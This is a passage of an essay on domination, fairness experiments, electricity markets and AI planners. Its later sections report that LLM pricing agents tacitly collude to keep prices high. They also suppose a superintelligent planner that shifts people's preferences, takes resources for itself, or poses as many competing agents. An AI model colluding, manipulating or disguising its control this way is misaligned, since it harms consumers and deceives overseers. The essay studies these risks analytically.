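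Pettit's theory holds that the mere possibility of uncontrolled interference makes people unfree. If other people's market decisions can upend anyone's life at any time, the theory implies that most people alive today are in the position of slaves. Sagar takes this as a reason to doubt the theory, not to abolish markets. The philosopher Gerald Gaus had earlier made a related charge. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor 2013) recounts Richard Dagger's reply that free exchange helps people to govern themselves.

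Dagger points to a benefit of markets but doesn't show that market rivals lack the power to interfere. A better answer seems to be that in a crowded market no single rival has much of that power. If one of forty tin buyers tries to ruin a competitor by outbidding him, the buyer overpays and the competitor goes to another seller. This answer preserves much of Pettit's position but changes the reason for it. People would be safe from one another because there are so many of them, and it would no longer matter much whether any of them meant harm. They would not have that protection under a single planner, whatever it intended.

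Sagar's cases also apply to machines. An allocator without intentions would be like the broken levee, because some government chose to depend on it and could have chosen otherwise. An allocator with intentions would be like the neighbour with the hose. The typesetter would have a complaint in both cases, but in the first it would be against the people who installed the machine. By Plant's argument about foreseeable harms, he has a similar complaint against the people who maintain the market's rules.

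### Domination without a particular dominator

Dorothea Gädeke, whose mugger appeared earlier as a counterexample to Sparks and Jayaram, goes further than Sagar. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) distinguishes an opportunistic power to interfere from a robust one. A rapist in a society that treats women as equals has only opportunistic power, because anyone who came along would stop him. In a sexist society his power is robust, since the police won't charge him and the courts won't convict him, no matter who comes along. That power comes from the people who excuse him, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents. None of them dominates the victim, but the domination could not exist without them.

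It follows that domination is a position and not something a person does. A husband in that society dominates his wife even if he hates the privilege and never uses it. It also follows that a woman can suffer domination with no dominator in her life at all. She may live and work only among women and still have no say in norms that define what her refusals mean. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, and describes it as dependence on the "accumulated will" of everyone who keeps the norms going. (Norms as such are not the problem. A language constrains its speakers too, but every speaker can help to change it.)

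This makes the absence of intention a much weaker excuse. Suppose a machine with no aims rates people's usefulness. Landlords refuse to let to anyone with a low rating, employers won't train them, and neighbours assume something is wrong with them. Nobody has decided to keep these people down, yet they have lost the standing to argue about what the rating means. Gädeke would call that domination, and a market that left the poor in the same position would be open to the same charge.

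A planner with intentions fits her account less well. She treats domination as a social practice between humans, so she sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien strong enough to rule without anyone's support. A new planner would need a lot of support from peripheral agents, such as drivers who deliver only what it approves and guards who turn people away from the stores. Once machines did all of this work, the planner would become the kind of being she sets aside, and her account would stop classifying it as a dominator at the very point when people had lost their last means of resisting it. This is surely a limit of a theory about human societies, and it doesn't count in the planner's favour.

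*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) defends the idea that agents can have power because of their place in a structure, and that this power can work without intentional action on their part. The political theorist Brian Barry had argued that getting what you want without intervening does not show that you have power. Suppose shopkeepers stop selling a newspaper because they guess that the planner dislikes it. The planner has done nothing, and may not even have noticed. Barry could call this luck, but the shopkeepers would not have bothered if the planner could do nothing to them.

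### Low offers from people and from chance

Psychologists and economists have measured how much people mind whether a loss comes from chance or from someone's choice. Many use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing an unfair offer costs that player money.

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, asked players to state the smallest share of $10 they would accept. Some heard that the offer came from the other player, who would keep the rest. Others heard that it came from a third party with nothing to gain, or from a random device.

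| Source of the offer | Average smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| The other player | $2.91 |
| A third party with no stake | $2.08 |
| A random device | $1.20 |

The average participant would refuse $2 if the other player offered it, but would readily accept it if chance set the amount. About half of the difference between the top and bottom rows remains when the person choosing the offer has no stake in it. Refusing cannot punish that person, who gets nothing either way. So people may object to someone deciding that they should have less, even when they have no greedy opponent to get even with. This fits Hayek's remark that a loss is easier to bear as misfortune than as an authority's decision.

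The same preference affects which risks people will take. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, gave participants in Boston a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. A participant who cared only about average winnings would take the gamble if the chance of $15 was at least about 29%. Chance settled the result in two versions, one with no second player and one in which a second player also received money. In the third, the "trust game", the second player chose between $15 for each player and $22 for themselves with $8 for the first player. Each participant named the lowest chance of $15 at which they would take the gamble.

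| Who or what decides | Participants who chose | Average lowest acceptable chance of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no second player | 25 | 37% |
| Chance, with a second player | 29 | 32% |
| The second player | 31 | 54% |

The amounts at stake in the last two rows are identical. If every dollar counts equally, a participant who insists on a 54% chance of the good result is treating the bad result as if it paid about $4.10 instead of $8, while one who insists on 32% is treating it as if it paid about $7.65. The difference of roughly $3.50 is one way to measure how much people dislike being betrayed. This dislike can also cost them money. If 40% of second players would choose the fair split, trusting them pays $10.80 on average, but someone who holds out for 54% gets only $10.

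Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same reluctance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. The gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the American, Swiss and Brazilian samples, according to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*. In the 2004 game, though, the second player always gained from the betrayal, so the game compares chance with a person who stands to gain. Unlike Blount's game, it doesn't test how people respond when a neutral person decides.

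### When price rises seem unfair

People often object to market prices in a way they do not object to rain, which suggests that they do not see the market as a natural environment. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reported telephone surveys of people in Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair. But 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to charge 30 cents more for each lettuce when a shortage had raised the grocer's own cost by 30 cents. The paper concluded that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and firms to their usual profit, so a firm may pass on a cost but may not exploit a shortage.

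By that standard, most people would object to the price rise that Hayek admired. When one tin mine floods and the price rises from 50 to 67, every other mine earns 17 more per tonne even though its costs have not changed.

Another pair of questions resembles the typesetter's case. A photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour. A nearby factory closes, and other shops can now hire similar workers for $7. If the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, 83% of respondents call it unfair. If the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, 73% find it acceptable. The labour market is the same in both questions, but people blame the owner for imposing the lower wage on someone who already had the job.

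People also look at who gains. When asked about a shop that finds one last popular doll in the week before Christmas and auctions it, 74% of respondents called this unfair. When the proceeds were to go to UNICEF, 79% thought it acceptable, although the doll goes to the highest bidder in both cases.

### What people resent and what wrongs them

These results don't show which losses are wrongs. The people who objected to the $20 shovels may have been mistaken, since at $15 the shovels go to whoever gets to the shop first, and a household with a blocked door may get there last. People can also have every reason for resentment and not feel it. Some women in Gädeke's sexist society, for example, will have grown up thinking its norms natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of domination allows for such cases, because under it people who suffer domination typically have *cause*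 for resentment, against a dominator or against institutions, whether or not they feel it.

The experiments do show that people react to what they believe about the source of a loss, and others can manipulate that belief. In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, for example, players shared 1,000 yen, and in one round a computerised lottery set the offer. The instructions did not give the lottery's range. The experimenters had programmed it to offer the second player either 200 or 300 yen, so they had ensured that the offer would be low and left only the choice between those two amounts to chance.

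An employer could do something similar on purpose. By Blount's figures, a worker who would refuse anything under $2.91 from a boss might accept $1.20 from a machine that seemed to generate the amount at random. If the boss chose the machine's settings, the boss saves $1.71 and the worker is no less wronged than if the boss had offered $1.20 directly.

### How people receive an AI that allocates

People's reactions to machines that hand out jobs or goods seem to vary. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Lee in which people thought hiring and work evaluation were less fair when done by an algorithm than by a human, but saw no such difference for mechanical decisions such as assigning work. Moving the typesetter to the warehouse is formally a way of assigning work. But an ordinary scheduling program only decides who does which task at a firm that people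 can leave, whereas the planner would be deciding what the typesetter is good for, which is much closer to hiring.

People may be less generous to an AI that has its own claim to a share. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players made offers to opponents labelled human or AI. When human proposers faced one of each, they offered the human 3.333 points on average and the AI 2.386. AI proposers also favoured the human, by 3.233 to 2.583, and the overall gap hardly changed over ten rounds. These results concern how people treat an AI that has a claim to a share, which is different from how they would react to a low share from an AI in charge.

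Whether an AI deserves to be treated as a neutral judge depends partly on the standard it applies. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models act as a social planner dividing indivisible goods, and compared their choices with those of human subjects. Unless told to be fair, the models maximised total welfare. Suppose Ann values three items at 50, 30 and 20, and Ben values them at 45, 25 and 15. Ann values each item more, so a planner that maximises the total gives her all three, for a total of 100. If Ben gets the first item instead, the total drops to 95, but he has something he values at 45. The division is also what economists call envy-free, because neither of them would prefer the other's share.

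The models in that study included Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked people and newer language models which allocations were fair. Both chose envy-free allocations most often. Proportional allocations, in which each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of what the whole is worth to them, came second, followed by those meeting several weaker standards. But a model may recognise a fair division and still not choose it when nobody has asked for fairness.

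### When each reaction would be right

People would be right to treat the planner's decisions as chance if it drew lots among people with equal claims and nobody had fixed the odds to suit themselves. But an opaque decision can easily look like a lottery without being one. Suppose the planner sends 100 of 1,000 typesetters to the mines, and 200 of the 1,000 have publicly criticised it. A fair draw would pick about 20 of the critics. If it picked 60, luck would not be a plausible explanation. People can run this check without understanding the planner's reasoning, provided they can get the lists and know which groups to compare.

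A planner would deserve to be treated as a neutral judge if it gained nothing from who got what and if the people under it had accepted its standard. Favoring neither Ann nor Ben is not enough, because the planner might still take Ben's last item to raise total welfare by 5 points, and Ben could reasonably ask who chose that rule. He could ask the same about a market, where how much people bid depends on their wealth.

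The planner would be an interested party if it wanted something from the result, or if it worked for someone who did. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies a simple case in which a language model splits money on a person's behalf. The model has no use for the money, but the person does, so anyone who treated its low offer as bad luck would be mistaken. A company that owned the planner would stand to gain in the same way.

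A planner with no owner would probably still have interests, because it would run on computers that need electricity, metal and people to maintain them. If seven tonnes of tin arrived for ten buyers and the planner took one tonne to repair its own circuits, it would be judging its own claim against theirs. It might have an excellent reason, since a better-equipped planner could make better plans for everyone, but officials who vote themselves larger budgets give much the same reason. The buyers would need somebody other than the planner to decide whether it should get that tonne.

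## Could a planner govern through prices and general rules?

The planner described so far hands out jobs and tin directly. It could instead leave people to buy, sell and choose their own work, and influence them only through prices and laws. The typesetter would find, just as he did in the market, that the warehouse paid best of the jobs open to him, and nobody would order him to take it. If the market's moral standing comes from its form, a planner could gain the same standing by copying that form.

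### Steering people with prices

Franklin-Hall doubted that the market manipulates people, but found it more plausible that a planner who uses prices to encourage virtue does. People who don't share the planner's values and are only looking for bargains would still end up living as the planner thinks they should.

Suppose a woman has 12 a week to spend on books and cinema tickets, which each cost 1 to supply. She values a week by multiplying the number of books by the number of tickets. If both sell for 1, she buys six of each, which she values at 36. The planner approves of books, so it raises the price of a ticket to 2 and cuts the price of a book to two thirds. She now buys nine books and three tickets. She still spends 12, and her purchases still cost 12 to supply, but she values the week at only 27. The planner has made her worse off by her own standard, even though she chose every item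 freely.

The planner could try to answer this objection by dropping its views about virtue and aiming only at efficiency. It would still have to choose among many efficient outcomes, which differ greatly in how well each person fares.

### The second welfare theorem

According to the second welfare theorem, a planner can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade at market prices. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) gives the classical assumptions as convex preferences, convex production and a continuity condition. Preferences are convex if people like a mixture of two bundles of goods at least as much as the worse of the two. Production is convex if any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible, which rules out start-up costs. Continuity means that a tiny change in a bundle never suddenly changes how someone ranks it. Textbook versions also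 assume that everyone takes prices as given, and that the planner can transfer wealth in lump sums that don't depend on how people behave.

Suppose there are 10 units each of two goods, and Ann and Ben both value what they hold by multiplying the two amounts. Each good has a price of 1, so total wealth is 20. The planner gives Ann *w* and Ben 20 − *w*. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so Ann buys *w*/2 of each good and Ben buys (20 − *w*)/2. Together they buy exactly 10 units of each, whatever *w* is.

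| Ann's wealth | Ann buys, of each good | Value to Ann | Ben buys, of each good | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 90.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every row is efficient. Ann and Ben would each give up a unit of one good only for at least a unit of the other, so no further trade can help one person without hurting the other. Every purchase is also voluntary. Yet the planner chose who would be rich, and that choice can't be seen in the prices, which are the same in all three rows. An auditor who checked every sale would find nothing wrong with the last row.

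A defender could rightly reply that people in ordinary markets also start with wealth that depends partly on the law, as Hale showed. But a legislature that changes inheritance tax doesn't pick a figure for Ann, whereas the theorem's lump sums push a planner towards picking one. If the planner takes more from Ann because she earns more, she may work less, and the transfer is no longer a lump sum. To avoid this, it has to base the transfer on something she cannot change, such as her natural talent. The more the planner knows about each person, the closer it can come to the theorem's ideal, and the more its redistribution consists of amounts set for particular people.

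Paying everyone the same grant would avoid this problem, because the planner would not need to know anything about Ann or Ben. It would also be a general rule of the kind Hayek preferred. But someone with a costly illness could reasonably ask who decided that equal amounts were fair. That question is outside the theorem, which shows only that the planner could reach other efficient outcomes too.

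### When an AI can change what people want

Perrier asks what else the theorem requires once some AI's abilities far exceed what the institutions governing the economy can check or respond to, and proves that the standard argument can then certify an outcome only if seven conditions hold. The first concerns convexity, and most of the others concern things that could be taken for granted in the classical theorem.

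For example, the institutions have to settle who counts, because "nobody is worse off" has no definite meaning until they decide whether an AI's losses matter. They have to protect directly any right that no quantity of goods could replace. If Ben's right to refuse a job is such a right, the planner cannot compensate for removing it with a larger *w*. An AI that ranks outcomes differently in different settings needs a stable rule about which ranking to use. The institutions must also govern AIs that copy or rewrite themselves, at least where this affects the outcome. Inspectors must be able to tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it in the market's data.

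The condition about manipulation applies most directly to a planner that governs through prices. In Perrier's account, prices and transfers are first announced, then the transfers are paid, and finally people trade. Suppose Ann and Ben have each received 10. Before they trade, an AI persuades Ben to want the first good much more, so he spends 8 of his 10 on it. Its price rises to 1.30 and the price of the second good falls to 0.70. Ben ends up with about 6.2 units of the first good and 2.9 of the second. By his original preferences, this is worth 17.6 to him instead of 25, while Ann's purchases are now worth 27.5 to her.

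Nobody took any wealth from Ben, and he may be delighted with what he bought. This weakens the contrast between a planner who promotes virtue and a market that serves people's own aims, because a sufficiently persuasive planner could promote virtue by first giving people the aims it preferred, without needing to change prices. Advertisers also change what people want, but they compete with one another and often fail. Perrier's conditions apply to the standard way of proving the theorem, and there may be other ways to support an efficient outcome, but they wouldn't make Ben's new wishes any more his own.

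### Electricity prices from a central program

In large parts of the United States, a central program already issues prices. Regional grid operators run wholesale electricity markets because supply and demand have to balance almost instantly, and power sent down one line affects the others. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, and the Texas operator's training slides, ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

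1. Plant owners submit offers that state how much electricity they would supply and at what price.
2. The day before, the operator chooses the cheapest mix of plants that can meet expected demand. The result commits buyers and sellers financially.
3. On the day itself, a program repeats the calculation every few minutes, using the latest offers and the physical limits of plants and lines. In Texas it issues new instructions and prices every five minutes.
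4. Each location gets its own price, which reflects the cost of the next unit of energy, losses along the lines, and congestion.
5. The operator settles any difference between the day-ahead schedule and what people actually supplied and used.

Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts. Plant A offers 100 megawatts at $20 a megawatt-hour, B offers 100 at $30, and C offers 100 at $80. If power from all three can reach the town, A supplies 100, B supplies 50, and both receive $30. Now suppose A and B are on the far side of a line that can carry only 120 megawatts. The program takes 100 from A, 20 from B and 30 from C. Any extra power for the town would have to come from C, so the price is $80 in the town and still $30 on the far side.

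Hogan (2021), in *Electricity Market Design and Zero-Marginal Cost Generation*, explains that the designers of electricity markets needed prices that would make it worthwhile for plant owners to follow the best pattern of production, which operators already knew how to calculate. They therefore worked in the same order as the second welfare theorem, which starts from an efficient allocation and then finds prices to support it.

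They also encountered cases that violate one of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose demand is 120 megawatt-hours. One plant can produce 100 at $30 each. Another can produce up to 100 at $40 each, but costs $500 to start. The operator needs 20 from the second plant. At any price below $45, that plant would lose money even at full output, so its owner would leave it off. Above $45, the owner would want to run it at full output. No price makes the owner want to produce 20. Hogan reports that operators handle such cases by adding side payments to the energy price. Here the operator could set a price of $40 and pay the second plant's $500 start-up cost.

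The program's users cannot check all of this themselves. Berkeley Lab's *Overview of Types of Relevant Knowledge* notes that the mathematical methods are well known but the operators' software is proprietary. Operators typically publish prices at once and details of the dispatch later. They also keep some discretion. An operator may call on a plant the market did not select if it needs that plant to keep the grid reliable (R Street Institute 2018).

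### Who governs the program

Regulators have the final say on the operators' rules. FERC approves the rules for most of these markets, while a state commission has the main responsibility in Texas. Some of the rules contain large judgements of value. When power is scarce in Texas, the price includes an estimate of how much spare capacity is worth. That estimate depends on the harm of cutting somebody off, which the rules value at $5,000 a megawatt-hour. Very roughly, if one more megawatt of spare capacity has a one in ten chance of preventing a cut, it is worth $500. According to ERCOT, the $5,000 falls to $2,000 once a measure of generators' earnings passes an annual threshold. Higher earnings for generators don't make a power cut less harmful to a household. Officials chose these figures, and the program uses them to calculate prices.

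People can challenge the officials. A company or consumer group can file a complaint with FERC and then appeal its decision in federal court. In Texas, the most important test came after the winter storm of February 2021. Operators were cutting off customers, but the program was producing prices well below the permitted maximum of $9,000. The state commission decided these prices must be wrong and had the operator raise them to the maximum. The power company Luminant sued. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its powers, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2024. Although Luminant lost, it could identify who had made the decision, read the order and contest it before independent judges.

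Admirers of Hayek disagree about whether these markets are a form of central planning. Littlechild and Kiesling (2021), in *Hayek and the Texas blackout*, think he would have approved of the competitive Texas system, including its operator, though they are less sure what he would have thought of the scarcity prices. Bradley (2023), in *Are Electricity ISOs/RTOs Government Central Planning?*, thinks the operators are government planners and that people who cite Hayek should oppose them. Bradley reports that he asked Vernon Smith, whose classroom experiments helped explain markets, whether the operators were central planners, and Smith replied that he didn't know.

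Both camps have a point, because the grid operator plans production centrally without the powers Hayek feared in a planner. It doesn't own the plants, and their owners decide what to offer. Its task is narrow, and a customer who dislikes the price of electricity can still buy food from and work for people the operator doesn't control. These markets weaken the objection to central calculation in itself. They give less support to the case for a planner that would calculate everything, because the regulators, courts and rival firms that restrain a grid operator don't depend on it for their living.

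### Rules that people can plan around

A planner might also limit itself to making good rules instead of managing outcomes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended something close to this in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay on how a very powerful AI could help people without taking over their lives. He started with the courts' practice of following earlier decisions, which he had once thought foolish because later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned that the practice makes the law predictable, so people can rely on it when they sign contracts and make plans. In his view, the law is there to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

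He illustrated the danger of a more active helper with an AI that wants a person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750, so it hands over $250 and leaves. This looks like little help, but the AI would have handed over the whole million if it had predicted that the person would do nothing. A second AI gives the person $1,000,000 and lets them keep whatever they earn.

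| The person earns | Total if the AI tops up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The first AI gives away much less money but makes the person's work pointless. With the second, every dollar the person earns leaves them a dollar better off. Yudkowsky concluded that the second AI helps more and constrains less. He suggested that an AI might do best to give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to use for their own purposes, and then not interfere. Gravity works without exceptions, for example, so people learn how it works and build wings instead of praying for their aeroplanes to be spared.

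This is a good account of what Hayek liked about general rules, and it gives a planner a more modest role than allocating everything. But one reader objected that rules good enough to improve on the world might be too complicated for people to plan around. Yudkowsky conceded that modern legal systems already have this problem, because no one can know all the regulations. A planner's rules would need to be fairly simple, even if more complicated ones would produce better results.

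The essay also raises a harder problem. Suppose the second AI gave its flat million because it had predicted the total and wanted the person to have exactly $1,999,750. Yudkowsky accepted that this would restore the original worry, although the AI's gift and the person's earnings would be the same as before. So the worry depends partly on how the AI arrived at its rule. People under an opaque planner could read the rule, but they couldn't tell whether the planner had chosen it for its general merits or for its effects on particular people.

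### Changing the rules

Even stable rules sometimes need changing, and whoever can change them has much of the power that the rules were supposed to remove. A planner that had promised to issue no orders could still keep the typesetter from mending shoes by taxing leather for everyone, and then canvas when he switched to it. Each tax is a general rule, but together they have the same effect as an order. A planner that could revise its rules every five minutes, as often as the Texas program revises prices, would give up very little power by agreeing to govern through rules.

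Forbidding all changes to the planner's rules would be worse, because society would be stuck with mistakes that everyone could see. Littlechild and Kiesling concluded that the scarcity pricing rules in Texas needed revising, both because of the blackout and because market conditions keep changing.

The electricity markets suggest a third arrangement, in which people make the rules and the planner only applies them. This would give the planner much less power. But the people writing the rules would want to know what each proposal would do, and the planner would be by far the best at predicting this. If it said that a tax on leather would make everyone richer, few legislators could show that it was wrong. They could ask rival forecasters, but only if someone had kept such forecasters operating.

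It would also help if no new rule could take effect for two years. The planner might foresee conditions that far ahead and still aim a rule at the typesetter, who would then have two years to object, find allies, or buy leather. Courts could also strike down rules that are general in form but fit only one person. Each of these protections depends on someone being able to say no to the planner.

### Many AI agents instead of one planner

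A society might avoid a single planner by letting many AI agents trade on behalf of people and firms. Such a market seems to have the feature that mattered most to Hayek, which is that no agent controls the overall outcome. But experiments with pricing programs show how it could lose that feature without anyone planning it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated sellers set prices using Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to cooperation.

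Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models do much the same, and far more quickly. Two agents each had to maximise a firm's long-run profit. Their instructions did not mention retaliation or suggest avoiding price wars, and the agents did not know their competitor was a machine. They still settled on high prices, and with one version of the instructions their profits came close to those of a monopoly. To test why, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Agents running GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the first experiments, also settled on high prices.

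*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures that show why an agent might learn to leave prices high. Four sellers who all charge the monopoly price of 2.05 earn about 0.20 each per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 in that round. But if the others respond and all four drop to the competitive price of 1.33, each earns only 0.08 per round. The first seller gains 0.14 once and then earns 0.12 less every round, so after two rounds at the competitive price it is worse off than if it had never cut its price.

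Lee filled the four places with inexpensive models from four companies and set their reasoning as low as possible. The middle column gives the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Sellers | Share of the gain from collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
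| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The four GPT sellers made poor profits, but customers were no better off, because prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices froze at 3.00, where every seller earned less than it would have under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Mixing two companies' models did not reliably reduce collusion, and Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did alone.

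Other experiments suggest that such collusion is fairly easy to disrupt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. With three patient agents the markup rose to 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices also depend on how firms use a model. Agents that set a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high, but agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competition when they faced each other. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that agents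 learn to charge more when they keep meeting the same partner.

These are small artificial markets, but there is some evidence from real ones. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

So dispersal depends on details that customers never see, such as how many sellers there are, which models they use and what data those models receive. A buyer in a market of four colluding agents can leave any one of them but will find much the same price at the others. The high price is an unauthored outcome, since nobody ordered it or agreed to it, but the buyer has still lost the protection that competition was supposed to provide. Competition law usually looks for an agreement between firms, and here there may be none. Assigning blame by conduct would also be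 harder, because in Lee's mixed markets Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers.

A superintelligent planner could exploit the same gap between form and substance. It might split itself into a million trading agents, each with its own account and customers, which would look like a market on paper. If the agents were all copies with the same aims, they could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could work out what the others would do.

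Independent superintelligences might restrain each other. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models AIs that want only what people produce. Suppose the people under one of these AIs produce 100 a year if they can keep 60, but only 20 if they expect to lose everything. An AI that seizes all 100 this year can get at most 20 a year afterwards, so a patient one takes 40 every year. If people can leave for a rival that takes 30, the first AI has to take less than 40. Thompson concludes that people do better with rivals to flee to than under a monopolist, and that even a monopolist has reason not to ruin them. But the rivals protect people only while they keep undercutting each other. If each learns that a cut to 30 will only provoke the other to cut as well, both may stay at 40, and people will gain nothing by moving.
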